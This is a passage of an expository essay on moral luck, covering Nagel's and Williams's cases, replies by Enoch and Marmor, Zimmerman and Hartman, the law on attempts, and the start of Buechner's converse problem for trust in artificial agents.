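# Moral luck, converse moral luck and trust in artificial agents

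## What moral luck is

Moral luck occurs when it is correct to judge a person morally for something that depends significantly on factors beyond that person's control. The usual example is two conscientious drivers who have both forgotten to get their brakes checked, and whose brakes then fail. One car rolls to a stop in an empty street. A child runs in front of the other, and the driver, who cannot stop, kills the child. The drivers were equally careless, and neither had any control over where a child would be. Yet people ordinarily blame the driver who killed the child far more, and that driver will probably agree with them.

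The philosopher Thomas Nagel set out the problem in *Moral Luck* (1979) with cases like this one. He also described a driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. If he was slightly negligent, for example by not having his brakes checked, he will blame himself for the death, although he would have blamed himself only slightly for the same negligence if no child had appeared. Nagel's essay began as a reply to a paper of the same title by Bernard Williams, who coined the phrase "moral luck". The two papers first appeared together in 1976, and most of the later discussion starts from them. Williams's revised version of 1981 is on the website Information Philosopher.

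### The control principle

Williams expected his phrase "moral luck" to suggest an oxymoron, as he recalled in a remark quoted at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004). It sounds like one because of what the entry calls the control principle, which holds that people can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it depends on factors they control. A corollary is that two people should not be morally assessed differently if the only other differences between them come from factors beyond their control.

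Both claims fit much of ordinary practice. If a woman steps on someone's toes, people tend to stop blaming her once they learn that a third person pushed her. If two drivers have taken every precaution and a dog runs under the wheels of one of them, few people think worse of that driver than of the other. In this debate "luck" means lack of control, which differs slightly from its everyday meaning. *Moral Luck*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the sunrise, which is beyond everyone's control, though nobody counts as lucky that the sun came up this morning.

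The two careless drivers differ in whether a child ran into the road and in what followed from that, which neither driver controlled. According to the corollary, they should therefore be assessed the same way, but people ordinarily blame one more than the other. To justify the extra blame, we must either find some further difference between the drivers or give up the corollary. Otherwise, we must accept that a very common way of blaming people is a mistake.

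The same conflict appears in criminal law. Nagel points out that attempted murder carries a lower penalty than murder, even when only a bulletproof vest or a bird flying into the bullet's path saved the victim. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why such an accident should reduce the punishment of someone who may be just as dangerous and wicked as a murderer. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, is partly in line with Hart's view, prescribing the same punishment for at least some attempts as for the completed crimes.

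Nagel considered and rejected the possibility that the control principle is an attractive but false generalisation, refuted by the case of the drivers. Everyone accepts physical force, involuntary movement and ignorance of the circumstances as excuses. If the principle only summarised these excuses, a few awkward cases would be a good reason to revise it. But he argued that when people notice a new way in which control was missing, they come to feel that the lack of control matters there too, and do not merely see what a theory would imply. He compared this with scepticism about knowledge, where ordinary standards for challenging a belief, applied consistently, threaten to leave nobody knowing anything.

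That is a claim about how the principle strikes people on reflection, so its weight depends on the reader's own reactions. But it explains why philosophers have treated the case of the drivers as a problem rather than as a counterexample to the principle.

### Four kinds of luck

Nagel distinguished four ways in which luck affects what people assess morally. He named only one, constitutive luck. The other names came later, "resultant" from Michael Zimmerman and "circumstantial" and "causal" from Daniel Statman. It helps to take the four in order, because someone who tries to protect moral assessment from one kind of luck will naturally base it on something that another kind affects.

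Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, as in the case of the two drivers. Nagel suggested that in such cases we ordinarily judge overall culpability by roughly multiplying the fault in the agent's mind by the seriousness of the outcome. This gives the right answer for the faultless driver, who gets no blame however terrible the accident. Taken literally, it would also assign no blame to the careless driver who hits nobody, since he causes no harm. Nagel thinks that driver still deserves some blame, so the formula can only be a rough guide.

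Nagel has a better argument that blame of this kind is a real moral judgement and not just the shock of the moment. Someone remembers that he has left a bath running with a baby in it. As he runs up the stairs, he already knows that if the baby has drowned, he has done something awful, and if it has not, he has been careless. Anybody else could also make both judgements before knowing which one applies.

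Applying the control principle here means disregarding the outcome. The driver did not control where a child happened to run, so we may assess him only for what he chose and intended. Adam Smith recommended this in the eighteenth century, but admitted that hardly anyone sticks to it in particular cases. Kant would have accepted it too, since he wrote that a good will that achieves nothing would still shine like a jewel. At this stage of the argument, people can still be assessed for their intentions, though no longer for results.

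Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices a person faces, and it affects which intentions people form. One man becomes an officer in a concentration camp, but would have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never come to power. Another leaves Germany on business in 1930 and lives harmlessly in Argentina, but would have become such an officer if he had stayed. The emigrant never formed a murderous intention because he had left on business. If the trip cannot count in his favour, neither can the absence of that intention. Under the control principle, we could then judge each man only by what he would have intended in different situations.

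Some readers will accept that result for a man who would have shot prisoners gleefully, because he seems like an undiscovered monster. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that the result is much harder to accept when the wrong is refusing shelter to a Jewish family on the run. Many people cannot be confident that they would have taken the family in, yet they do not think themselves as guilty as those who refused.

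What a person would do in a given situation depends on their inclinations, capacities and temperament, and luck in these is called constitutive luck. Nagel's example is an envious man, who hates the success of others. People condemn him for his envy even if he congratulates his rivals warmly and does nothing to spoil their success. His earlier choices may have strengthened the envy, but his genes, upbringing and company did much to cause it. If we discount those influences, we must also discount the choices he would have made in other situations, since they depend largely on his temperament. Kant thought that something would still remain, because morality demands virtue of everyone, so everyone must be able to choose rightly even against their own temperament.

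Causal luck is luck in how earlier circumstances determine what a person does, including even the bare act of will. Suppose that one of the drivers did remember the brakes in the morning and decided to leave them for another week. If a chain of causes that began before his birth led to that decision, he had no more control over the start of the chain than over the child's path into the road. This is the problem of free will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats causal luck as redundant, on the ground that character and circumstances already cover everything that could determine an act. Redundant or not, causal luck takes the act of will out of a person's control, as the other kinds of luck did with results, then actual intentions, then hypothetical intentions and the character behind them. Nagel writes that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point".

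The argument works by repetition. A person is blameworthy for something only as far as he controls it, and whatever part he seems to control turns out, on closer inspection, to depend on further things he does not control. This is compatible with people having control in the everyday sense; the driver, for example, could have telephoned the garage. A critic may want to stop the repetition early and say that everyday control over a choice is enough. The critic must then explain why uncontrolled causes of a choice should matter less than its uncontrolled effects, which is harder than it looks. Nagel himself believed that "in a sense the problem has no solution", because people see what they do both from inside, as their own deeds, and from outside, as events in a world they did not make.

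### Williams's painter and lorry driver

Nagel's careless driver and failed assassin are blameworthy whatever happens, and luck affects only how blameworthy they are. Gerald Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, describes this as a concern roughly internal to morality. On Lang's reading, Williams instead asked whether luck could put a person partly beyond ordinary moral criticism. He was challenging the Kantian view that moral value is immune to luck and more important than any other kind of value. That view is attractive because it offers the consolation that anyone can be good, even though health, talent and money are distributed unequally.

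Williams's main case is a painter whom he calls Gauguin, without claiming historical accuracy. This Gauguin cares about his family and knows that leaving them will probably be grim for them, but he leaves anyway for a life in which he can really paint. Nobody, Gauguin included, can tell in advance whether he has the gift. Williams claimed that only success will justify the choice, so Gauguin has a basis for thinking that he was justified in what he did only if he succeeds.

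No rule could have settled beforehand whether Gauguin was justified in leaving his family. A rule that permits great artists to do so would not have helped him, because he did not yet know whether he was one. If the rule instead covered anyone convinced of his own greatness, it would reward self-delusion. Williams doubted that requiring the conviction to be reasonable would help, and asked whether Gauguin was supposed to consult professors of art.

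How Gauguin fails also matters. If an injury on the way to Tahiti ends his painting for good, his family has suffered for nothing, but the injury doesn't show that he was wrong, and he will never know whether he was. Williams called this extrinsic luck, since it comes from outside the project. If he reaches Tahiti, paints for years and turns out to be mediocre, the failure is intrinsic, and only this kind leaves him positively unjustified. The outcome matters because a successful Gauguin, unlike a failed one, judges his decision from within a life that gets much of its meaning from that decision. He therefore cannot regret it at the deepest level, however sorry he is for his family.

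Nagel was not persuaded that this is *moral* luck. Success may determine how Gauguin feels about his past, but that feeling need not be a moral one. If it were, Gauguin could have said in advance that his choice would be justified if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he did not, just as the person running up to the bathroom can say how each outcome would be judged. Nagel evidently doubted that morality worked this way in such a case, since success would not allow Gauguin to justify himself to others. Williams replied that an act can be justified and still leave particular people with a justified complaint, as often happens in politics. But he was prepared to give up the claim that Gauguin's justification is a moral one, and to say that the luck lies in how Gauguin's life and its justification relate to morality.

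A blunter objection is that whether a decision was rational seems to depend on what the person had reason to believe when he made it, such as what evidence he had of talent, what was likely to happen to his family, and whether the South Seas would help his work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this objection and calls Williams's argument "fairly unimpressive". The objection is decisive if "justified" means "reasonable at the time", but it may not apply to a claim about whether a man can later stand by what he did, which is closer to what Williams describes. Lang examines six interpretations of Gauguin's justification and disputes them all, so the uncertainty does not come only from careless reading. As evidence that luck changes how much blame a person deserves, Gauguin's case is much weaker than that of the two drivers.

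Williams's second well-known case, which has lasted better, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that no spectator feels, not even a passenger sitting next to him. Williams called this agent-regret, which is regret at having caused harm, even without fault. The person regrets what they did, not only what happened. Williams also used the term for voluntary acts, but the faultless case made it famous. Other people will try to comfort the driver by telling him that he could not have helped it, and they are right to try, but they would have some doubt about a driver who accepted the comfort too readily.

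People also express agent-regret through what they do. The driver, for example, may want to make amends. Paying compensation is not enough to show agent-regret, because a person might pay only because it would be unfair to leave the victim with the bill. Williams's test is to imagine that an insurer has paid the victim, from premiums that somebody else covered. The agent feels agent-regret if, knowing this, he would still feel that *he* ought to do something. If the news would settle his unease, he regards the harm as an outsider would, as a cost that somebody had to bear.

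The driver's special regret also has a sceptical explanation. Real drivers can almost never be sure that they did everything they could, so the regret may just be a reasonable suspicion that he could have driven a little slower or watched the pavement more closely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives this explanation, which is plausible for most actual accidents. It explains Williams's original case less well, because a driver who somehow knew for certain that he was blameless would still have killed a child, and it would still be strange if he felt only what the passenger feels.

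None of this makes the lorry driver's case one of moral luck in Nagel's sense. He feels terrible but is not to blame, which is consistent with the control principle. The case does show that a person's relation to a harm can matter to him and to others even when nobody thinks he deserves blame.

### What people assess

Whether luck makes a moral difference depends partly on the kind of moral judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes several. If the judgement concerns states of affairs, luck obviously matters. In the case of the two drivers, a street with a dead child in it is worse than an empty one. This doesn't threaten the control principle, which governs assessments of people. Nagel insisted that blaming someone means judging *him*, not just saying it is bad that something happened.

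Judgements of character concern what a person is like. The drivers are equally careless, so these judgements are the same for both, though constitutive luck may have made both of them forgetful. Judgements of acts concern right and wrong. Both drivers did something equally wrong if their acts are described as driving on neglected brakes, but only one driver's act can also be described as killing somebody.

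Judgements of blameworthiness concern whether a person deserves blame, and how much. In these judgements, ordinary opinion treats the drivers most differently and the control principle most plainly rules out doing so. Much of the literature deals only with this question. Some philosophers accept that luck can add to the things a person is responsible for but deny that it can make the person more blameworthy. Blameworthiness is the main concern from here on, so "moral luck" without qualification means luck in how blameworthy someone is.

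The question also comes up for artificial agents, meaning software systems and robots that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. Two identical driving systems can run the same risk on two streets, and only one of them hit a child. Whether anyone, the system or the people behind it, is more to blame because of the collision depends on what an agent must be like for moral luck to affect it. The answer may also bear on when people have good reason to trust such systems.

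## The main replies to the problem of moral luck

People ordinarily blame a driver who kills a child more than an equally careless driver who hits no one, and the control principle rules that out. Some philosophers accept the principle and reject the extra blame. Others think the extra blame is justified, and conclude that the principle is false or covers less than it seems to. Nagel accepted both the principle and the extra blame, and thought the conflict had no solution. Many philosophers combine these replies, most often by denying that luck in outcomes matters while accepting that luck in circumstances does.

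### Luck makes no difference to blame

In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor compare two drunk drivers, Arnold and Brian. Both drive home from a party knowing that they have had too much to drink, and both go through a red light. Arnold gets home without incident, but Brian hits and kills a pedestrian. The argument that they are equally blameworthy has two premises. The first is that a person is blameworthy for some aspect of what he did only to the extent that he is morally responsible for it. The second is that his moral responsibility for the consequences depends only on what he could have assessed beforehand, such as how likely they were given what he knew. Arnold and Brian knew the same things and took the same risk, so on these premises they are equally to blame.

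The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which anybody who thinks Brian is worse will reject. Enoch and Marmor point out that people are responsible for their actions only under some descriptions. Suppose that Brian's victim was about to invent a cure for AIDS. Brian would then have caused millions of deaths, but hardly anyone would hold him morally responsible for them. So causing an outcome is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. But Brian could not have foreseen the loss of a cure, whereas people warn drunk drivers that they may kill a pedestrian. A defender of moral luck can therefore say that a person is responsible for the foreseeable harm he actually causes. The dispute then becomes one about the burden of proof. Enoch and Marmor treat the control principle as well supported from the start, and claim only that their opponents have not given strong enough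 reasons to abandon it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two later arguments with different starting points. Enoch compares blame with judgements of rationality. When a basketball coach decides who takes the last shot of a tied game, we judge her choice by the odds she had, whether or not the ball goes in. This shows that we can assess a choice without looking at its outcome, but it leaves open whether blame is an assessment of this sort. Matt Talbert (2024) starts from two assassins who shoot the same victim. In one version either bullet would have killed him, and in another it took both. Theories of causation differ on whether each assassin contributed more to the death in the first version or the second. But someone who switched from one theory to another would hardly change his mind about how much blame the assassins deserve. Talbert infers that a person's causal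 contribution to an outcome makes no difference to his blameworthiness, and therefore that the outcome doesn't either. A defender of moral luck could answer that blame depends on whether a person caused the death at all, not on how large a share he had in it.

The obvious objection is that Brian will get a longer sentence than Arnold, and that most people think he ought to feel worse for years. Enoch and Marmor accept much of this. They distinguish the factual question of how blameworthy someone is from the practical questions of whether it is right to punish him, condemn him or expect remorse from him, which also depend on other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports a related suggestion by Susan Wolf, who thinks there is an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions even beyond what one is responsible for. It resembles generosity, since it means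 giving more than justice requires. Brian would lack this virtue if he shrugged off the death, and we can say so without thinking him more blameworthy than Arnold.

Critics doubt that the distinction will hold. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that once we grant that Brian should blame himself more, we have no good reason to deny that he is more to blame. On a more theoretical version of this objection, being blameworthy simply *is* being a fitting target of reactions like resentment. Enoch and Marmor reply that we resent people because they are to blame, so resentment can't explain blameworthiness. They add that even on the rival theory, only some reactions could make up blameworthiness, and punishment would not be among them because it serves many other purposes. This reply handles punishment well but resentment badly, and resentment is their own example of a reaction that might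 be part of blameworthiness. The pedestrian's family will resent Brian more than anyone resents Arnold. To be consistent, someone who denies moral luck must say that the extra resentment is understandable but not justified.

Enoch and Marmor offer a clearer case for testing agent-regret than the lorry driver. A hundred people will die unless you pull the right one of two handles. You can pull only one, you have no way to tell which is right, and you guess wrong. Enoch and Marmor think it would be irrational to reproach yourself, and they take this to support the sceptical explanation that the lorry driver's regret comes from doubts about his own care. The case does suggest that self-reproach depends on such doubts. But Williams claimed only that the person who caused a harm would feel something that a bystander does not, and many people who had pulled the wrong handle would surely feel it.

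### What a crash reveals

According to the evidential reply, people who blame Brian more may do so because they infer from the death that he was driving more carelessly. We seldom know exactly how careless somebody was, and a crash is evidence of carelessness. A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong that evidence can be.

Suppose that half of all drivers are careful and crash on 1 trip in 1,000, while the other half are reckless and crash on 1 trip in 100. In 200,000 trips, half of them by each group, careful drivers will have about 100 crashes and reckless drivers about 1,000. If all we know about a driver is that he has just crashed, the chance that he is one of the reckless ones is

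(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.005 / 0.0055 ≈ 0.91.

The crash raises the chance that the driver is reckless from 50% to about 91%. A safe trip lowers it only to 49.8%, because reckless drivers nearly always get home safely too. On these numbers, it is reasonable to think much worse of a driver who has crashed than of one who has not, even though the crash itself adds nothing to anyone's guilt.

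Now suppose that a camera in the car has already shown that the driver was reckless. The chance that he was reckless is then 100%, whether he killed someone or parked safely outside his house. Recklessness comes in degrees, so if the footage were incomplete, a crash might still be evidence that he was going faster than we thought. But once we know how much risk he took and what he knew about it, we can't learn anything more about his recklessness from the outcome.

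The evidential reply can explain why we blame unlucky drivers more in ordinary life, but it cannot justify blaming Brian more than Arnold, because the example stipulates that they were equally reckless. People who know this and still blame Brian more are either following a habit from cases where outcomes are informative or responding to something other than evidence. The first explanation fits the evidential reply better, but the reply does not prove it, and experiments can help to show which is right. Enoch and Marmor also note that other evidence can outweigh a crash, and might show that Arnold was more reckless than Brian despite his better luck.

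Enoch and Marmor think the reply works better for luck in circumstances. Suppose Green and White are each determined to kill Orange, and White arrives to find that Green has already done it. If Green says that White is just as bad, White can answer that nobody will ever know whether that is true. Nothing else we could learn about White would be as good evidence as a killing. Enoch and Marmor find support for this in the fact that we think worse of people the closer they came to doing wrong. That makes sense if closeness is evidence of what they would have done, but it would be puzzling if we judged people only by what they did.

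### What a person would have done

Michael Zimmerman has worked out the denial of moral luck more thoroughly than anyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, he distinguishes the scope of a person's responsibility (which things he is responsible for) from its degree (how responsible he is). Brian is responsible for a death and Arnold is not, so Brian is responsible for more things, but not to a greater degree. This allows that ordinary opinion is partly right, and it explains how people could mistakenly infer "he is more to blame" from "he has more to answer for".

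Zimmerman then applies the same reasoning to circumstances. George shoots Henry after an insult. Georg would have shot Henrik in the same way, but he is deaf and never heard the insult. In other versions of the case, he is too timid, or too thick-skinned to care. On Zimmerman's view, luck cannot affect how blameworthy a person is. Since only luck kept Georg from killing, Zimmerman concludes that Georg is as blameworthy as George. Georg made no attempt and had no plan, so there is nothing he is responsible *for*. The scope of his responsibility is zero, but its degree is the same as George's, because of what he would freely have done.

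This view has serious drawbacks. Each of us would have done countless terrible things in some situation or other, and countless admirable ones, and the view counts all of them when judging us. It also requires a fact about what Georg would *freely* have done, and some philosophers doubt that there is one. Zimmerman concedes that the view doesn't remove luck entirely, because if some trait is essential to who Georg is, it makes no sense to ask what he would have done without it.

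Hartman raises a different objection in *Accepting Moral Luck*. Charles likes to gamble but has never been reckless. He could easily have lost his job, and if he had, he would have gone to the nearest casino and freely gambled away the family's savings. But he still has his job, has no such plan, and thinks that gambling away one's savings is wrong. His wife Jan learns from an angel what he would have done and blames him for it. Hartman holds that part of the point of blame is to protest against the attitude expressed in what someone did, and to invite him to feel remorse or make amends. Charles has neither done anything nor adopted any attitude that Jan could protest against, and her blame would only bewilder him. If even Jan, who knows what he would have done and has a stake in the savings, cannot intelligibly blame Charles, it is hard to see in what sense he deserves blame.

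Zimmerman's side can answer that blame may be pointless even when a person deserves it. Hartman accepts this and claims only to have given some evidence that Charles is not blameworthy, which seems about right. The example is persuasive because Charles would do wrong only after a misfortune. It would be less persuasive if it were about White, who has a gun in his pocket and plans to use it.

The view can be made less extravagant by counting something as luck only if it could easily have failed to happen. Kosterec (2026), in *On the Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, defends this "modal" version against four objections, arguing that they apply it to cases it was never meant to cover. The restriction helps with far-fetched possibilities, but not with Charles, who could easily have lost his job.

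Another reply accepts that circumstances affect what people deserve but denies that this is unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives Philip Swenson's example of Alice, who comes across a drowning child and rescues him, and Claire, who takes a similar walk and meets nobody. Suppose that Alice was 90% likely to rescue the child, and that she earns 10 units of praise for doing so but would have earned 90 units of blame for walking on. Her expected score was 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as Claire's. Alice therefore had no unfair advantage, and only her own choice put her ahead. The sum is zero because of the numbers Swenson picked, so he needs a reason to think that praise and blame balance like this in general. Roger Crisp offers a partial reason, which is that a harder choice earns more praise if a person gets it right and less blame if he gets it wrong. Even so, it was a matter of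 luck that Alice could earn this praise and Claire could not.

### Luck does make a difference

Hartman accepts moral luck in outcomes, circumstances and character, and defended it in *In Defense of Moral Luck* (2017). He argues by analogy rather than from the reaction that the driver who kills is worse, because his opponents have the opposite reaction and the argument would stop there. His summary of the book's case uses the example of three hired assassins. Sneezy is about to fire when a sneezing fit stops her. Off-Target fires, but the bullet hits a bird instead. Bullseye fires and kills her target.

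Hartman addresses philosophers who accept moral luck in circumstances but deny it in outcomes, which he says is the most popular position. Luck in circumstances separates Sneezy from Off-Target, and luck in outcome separates Off-Target from Bullseye. The two women in each pair have the same plan and very similar states of mind, but one brings about something further by her own choice, a shot in the first pair and a death in the second. Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy, since Sneezy never actually tried to kill anyone. Hartman concludes by analogy that Bullseye is probably more blameworthy than Off-Target. Moore had argued that luck is luck, and must matter everywhere if it matters anywhere, but Hartman thinks this only restates the disagreement.

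A critic can reply that Off-Target and Bullseye freely did the same thing, while Sneezy and Off-Target did not. If people are blameworthy only for their free actions, this difference undermines the analogy. Hartman answers that this principle needs an argument, and that without one it merely repeats the view he is attacking. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises a more damaging worry, which is that many people will think Sneezy just as blameworthy as Off-Target. Luck in circumstances seems to matter most in cases like that of the emigrant to Argentina, who never planned a murder, but he resembles a camp officer much less than Off-Target resembles Bullseye. The analogy is therefore weaker in the cases where its premise is more plausible. Hartman can use examples like Charles to show that circumstances sometimes affect blameworthiness, but these examples do not show that a sneeze affects it.

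Hartman also has to explain why so many people feel that the two drivers are equally to blame. He borrows John Greco's distinction between a person's moral record (the particular things she deserves praise or blame for) and her moral worth (how good or bad a person she is). On this account, the driver who kills is no worse a *person* than the other, and people wrongly infer that she is no more to blame. Zimmerman defends the opposite view with a similar explanation. Both men agree that the drivers are equal in one respect and unequal in another, and each accuses the other side of confusing the two. As Hartman acknowledges, this kind of explanation has force only if there are independent reasons to think the intuition being explained is mistaken.

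Michael Otsuka tries to replace the control principle with a weaker one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he holds that a person is blameworthy only if he could have avoided blame altogether. A driver who did everything right and still hit a dog is therefore not to blame at all. But a driver who freely chose to speed took a gamble, and he may be more blameworthy if he kills a dog than if he gets home safely. Otsuka adds that the owner of the dead dog can reasonably resent him more than the owner of a dog that escaped can. This view fits most people's judgements well and explains why the control principle looks convincing in cases of pure accident. The natural objection again draws on Zimmerman's distinction. The speeding driver has a death to answer for, but on Zimmerman's view he is no more to blame than if the dog had escaped. The dispute then depends on whether the owner's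 extra resentment is justified or merely understandable, a question that also caused difficulty for the denial of moral luck.

Özbe (2026), in *Moral Luck, Blameworthiness and mens rea*, applies the idea of a moral gamble to only some cases. Two drivers who text at the wheel both risk becoming more blameworthy by hitting someone, so if only one of them does, that driver is more blameworthy. But an assassin who misses is no less blameworthy for missing. One attraction of this view is that the assassin already wanted the death, so the death adds less to what we can blame him for. But the view allows bad luck to make the careless driver more blameworthy and not the assassin. Someone who denies moral luck will ask why a pedestrian in the car's path should matter so much more than a bird in the bullet's path, when nobody controls either.

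In *Higher-Order Control* (2025), Carlson, Johansson and Nyman use the idea of control to argue against those who deny moral luck. In their example, Celia can copy one person's mental states into another, moment by moment. She flips a coin and, because of how it lands, copies Alf's mind into Bo. Alf then does various bad things, and Bo, under Celia's manipulation, does very similar things with equally bad results. Alf seems much more blameworthy, because he controls what he does and Bo does not. But neither of them controlled which of them would be in control, since that depended on the coin. So something beyond their control affects how blameworthy they are.

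In the conference abstract *Moral luck and higher-order control*, Huete Rodríguez (2026) replies that the manipulation destroys Bo as the individual she was. We therefore refrain from judging her at all, as we would a complete stranger to the deeds, rather than judging her less blameworthy than Alf. Carlson and colleagues had anticipated a similar reply, and offer a second version of the case in which the manipulator only occasionally makes Bo decide as he wishes. Bo clearly survives that, and still seems less blameworthy than Alf for what the manipulator makes her do, so the reply from personal identity does not cover this version.

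A better reply is that the control principle itself handles Alf and Bo correctly, because Alf controlled what he did and Bo didn't. Only its corollary fails, which says that two people deserve the same assessment if they differ only in factors beyond their control. Someone who denies moral luck can therefore give up the corollary in cases where luck takes away a person's control, which everyone already treats as an excuse, and keep it for the two drivers, who had equal control over their driving. Carlson and colleagues challenge their opponents to find a relevant difference between their case and the standard ones, and the loss of control looks like one. Still, their argument shows that the denial cannot be right in its simplest form, which says that nothing beyond a person's control can affect how blameworthy she is. Nyman (2024) gives another reason to reject that form. Nobody controls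 which moral principles are correct, yet whether a person deserves blame or praise for an act depends on which ones are.

### Murder and attempted murder

People have disagreed about how to punish attempts since Plato's *Laws*, and the dispute is a useful test because they have had to write down their answers. If punishment should depend only on how blameworthy an offender is, and luck cannot affect blameworthiness, then a shooter whose bullet hits a bird instead of the intended victim should get the same sentence as one who kills. In the United States, the shooter who hits the bird gets a shorter sentence, so either one of the two assumptions is false or the law is unjust.

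People who accept moral luck can reject the second assumption and defend the law: Bullseye deserves more punishment than Off-Target because she is more blameworthy. People who deny moral luck can call for reform, or they can reject the first assumption and look for reasons unrelated to blame to punish killers more, such as deterrence or the cost of punishing. Enoch and Marmor are willing to do both. Evidence is one such reason, since a failed attempt may mean that the gunman was half-hearted, but this doesn't apply when a bird stopped the bullet. Deterrence does not obviously help either. A lower penalty might give a gunman who has missed some reason not to fire again, but that is an argument for leniency towards people who stop, whatever stopped the first bullet.

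The Model Penal Code takes the contrasting approach, punishing at least some attempts as severely as the completed crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that a number of legal theorists favour this. We would expect equal punishment if outcomes made no difference to blame and punishment followed blame. Özbe's view would suggest equal penalties for the two assassins, but a heavier penalty for the texting driver who hits someone than for the one who does not.

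So appealing to the law does not settle whether moral luck exists. Those who draft criminal codes disagree, and a lower penalty for attempts may reflect a judgement about blame, some other purpose or a mistake. The law is harder for deniers of moral luck to explain in one respect, because they need a separate justification for each gap between penalties that they want to keep. They cannot argue that an offender deserves a heavier penalty because he caused more harm. They do have a good justification for compensation. Enoch and Marmor point out that an investor who made a sensible decision is not entitled to her money back when it goes wrong. Similarly, it can be fair for a careless driver to pay for the damage he happens to cause, because somebody has to bear the cost and he took the risk.

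### Nagel's view that there is no solution

Nagel reaches his own position by applying the control principle to each kind of luck in turn. He thinks that as less remains under a person's control, we come to see actions as events and people as things. Eventually, nothing is left to attribute to a responsible self, and we see only part of a larger sequence of events, which we can deplore or celebrate but not blame or praise anyone for.

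A sceptic about responsibility would accept this and conclude that nobody is ever blameworthy. Nagel does not take this drastic solution, because he thinks the idea of agency does not fit into a world of events. He therefore keeps the principle, the facts that undermine control, and the practice of blame, and says that they conflict.

The best objection is that the argument requires too much control. Many philosophers who think that free will is compatible with determinism hold that a person is in control when he can recognise good reasons and act on them. He is responsible for how he uses that ability even if causes he never chose gave it to him, as long as they left it intact. Carlson and colleagues add that if responsibility required control over whether one has control, it would presumably also require control over *that*, and so on without end, and no human being has control of that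 sort. On this view, Nagel finds control missing only because he sets a standard for it that nothing could meet.

A defender of Nagel can reply that people already apply the higher standard when they learn about a wrongdoer's terrible childhood and hesitate to blame them. And if uncontrolled causes do not excuse a choice, its uncontrolled effects may also count, which would make Brian more to blame than Arnold. Enoch and Marmor recognise that their case against moral luck fails if we have no more control over pulling a trigger than over the bullet's flight or the skill of the doctor who treats the victim. They think that all of morality would fail with it, and conclude that some distinction between what we control and what we don't, however rough, must be defensible. But this shows only that moral judgement depends on the distinction, which Nagel could accept. He doubted whether anything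 in the world, seen from outside, corresponds to it.

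## Two standpoints on an action, and the converse problem

Nagel traced the problem of moral luck to two ways of seeing an action, as something a person does and as an event among other events. Jeff Buechner (2025) used this contrast to define the problem in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents*. He also proposed a converse problem, in which an act looks acceptable, or only slightly wrong, to the person who did it but seriously wrong from the outside.

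### Seeing an action from inside and from outside

From the inside, people have a rough sense of where they end and the rest of the world begins. A driver can tell turning the wheel from having it wrenched out of her hands, and being impatient from having a bad knee. She feels guilty, proud or ashamed about what she counts as her own. According to Nagel, she still feels this way after accepting that she did not choose her nature, the decisions she had to make, or the circumstances that gave her acts their consequences.

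People also take this internal view of others. When they blame someone, they assume that the person has a self like theirs and that the act came from it. Nagel treats a wrongdoer's guilt and other people's indignation at him as two sides of one attitude. So a bystander who is indignant with the careless driver is taking the internal view of her.

On the external view, the same accident is a series of events. The brakes wore down, the driver forgot about them, and a child ran into the road. Her forgetfulness has a history too, and no one seems to step in and start anything at any point in it. Nagel adds that the problem would remain if determinism were false. If nothing caused the driver to put off going to the garage, the delay would be an uncaused event, and it would be no easier to see as her doing.

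Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, makes a similar point about action in general. An objective description of someone raising an arm might mention nerve impulses, chemical reactions, and the movements of bones and muscles. If we add what the person feels and perceives, the list of things that happen gets longer, but it still includes nothing that anybody does. This puzzle is wider than the problem of free will, since it applies even to the activity of a spider. Nagel treats action as a basic category, which we cannot explain in purely physical terms or in other mental terms. On this view actions are real, but it leaves open how they fit with the rest of the world.

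In *A Passion for the Beyond*, his review of the book for the London Review of Books, Williams explains that objectivity for Nagel is a style of understanding, not a way in which some things exist. We understand an experience or thought objectively when we describe it from outside, as part of a wider account that gives it no special place. A passer-by who saw the accident has his own point of view, which an objective account would also have to describe, so his view is not objective in this sense just because he was not driving.

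Nagel's essay on moral luck refers here to P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which uses "objective" to describe an attitude. Gary Watson's introduction to *Free Will* (1982) explains that Strawson contrasted this attitude with resentment, gratitude and the other feelings people have as participants in ordinary relationships. Someone who takes the objective attitude is concerned with treatment and consequences, as people usually are with small children or the deranged. Strawson denied that we ever adopt it merely because we accept that somebody's behaviour had causes. He also thought that the practice of holding each other responsible neither needs nor permits an outside justification. Nagel thinks the challenge to this practice comes from inside it, since people who blame each other already discount things that merely happened.

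The external view can also trouble someone who is still making up her mind. *Freedom, Transparency and the Public Sphere* (1998) describes a dilemma Nagel found in the wish for autonomy. A person who wants to be certain that no unknown influence is deciding for her will look for whatever makes her reasons count as reasons for her. If she takes this search far enough, she will see several ways the world might continue, but nothing she could call a choice. Drawing on Donald Davidson and Jürgen Habermas, the paper suggests that she can avoid the dilemma because autonomy does not require a totally objective view.

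### Buechner's definition and the uninspected tyre

Buechner's example is a man who neglects to have his tyres inspected. In one version, a tyre blows while he is driving, but the car hits nobody and damages nothing. In the other, the car kills a pedestrian. Buechner counts the neglect as an action, and observes that we judge the same action much less harshly when it does no harm. So far this is the problem as Nagel presented it, except that Nagel's example involved brakes.

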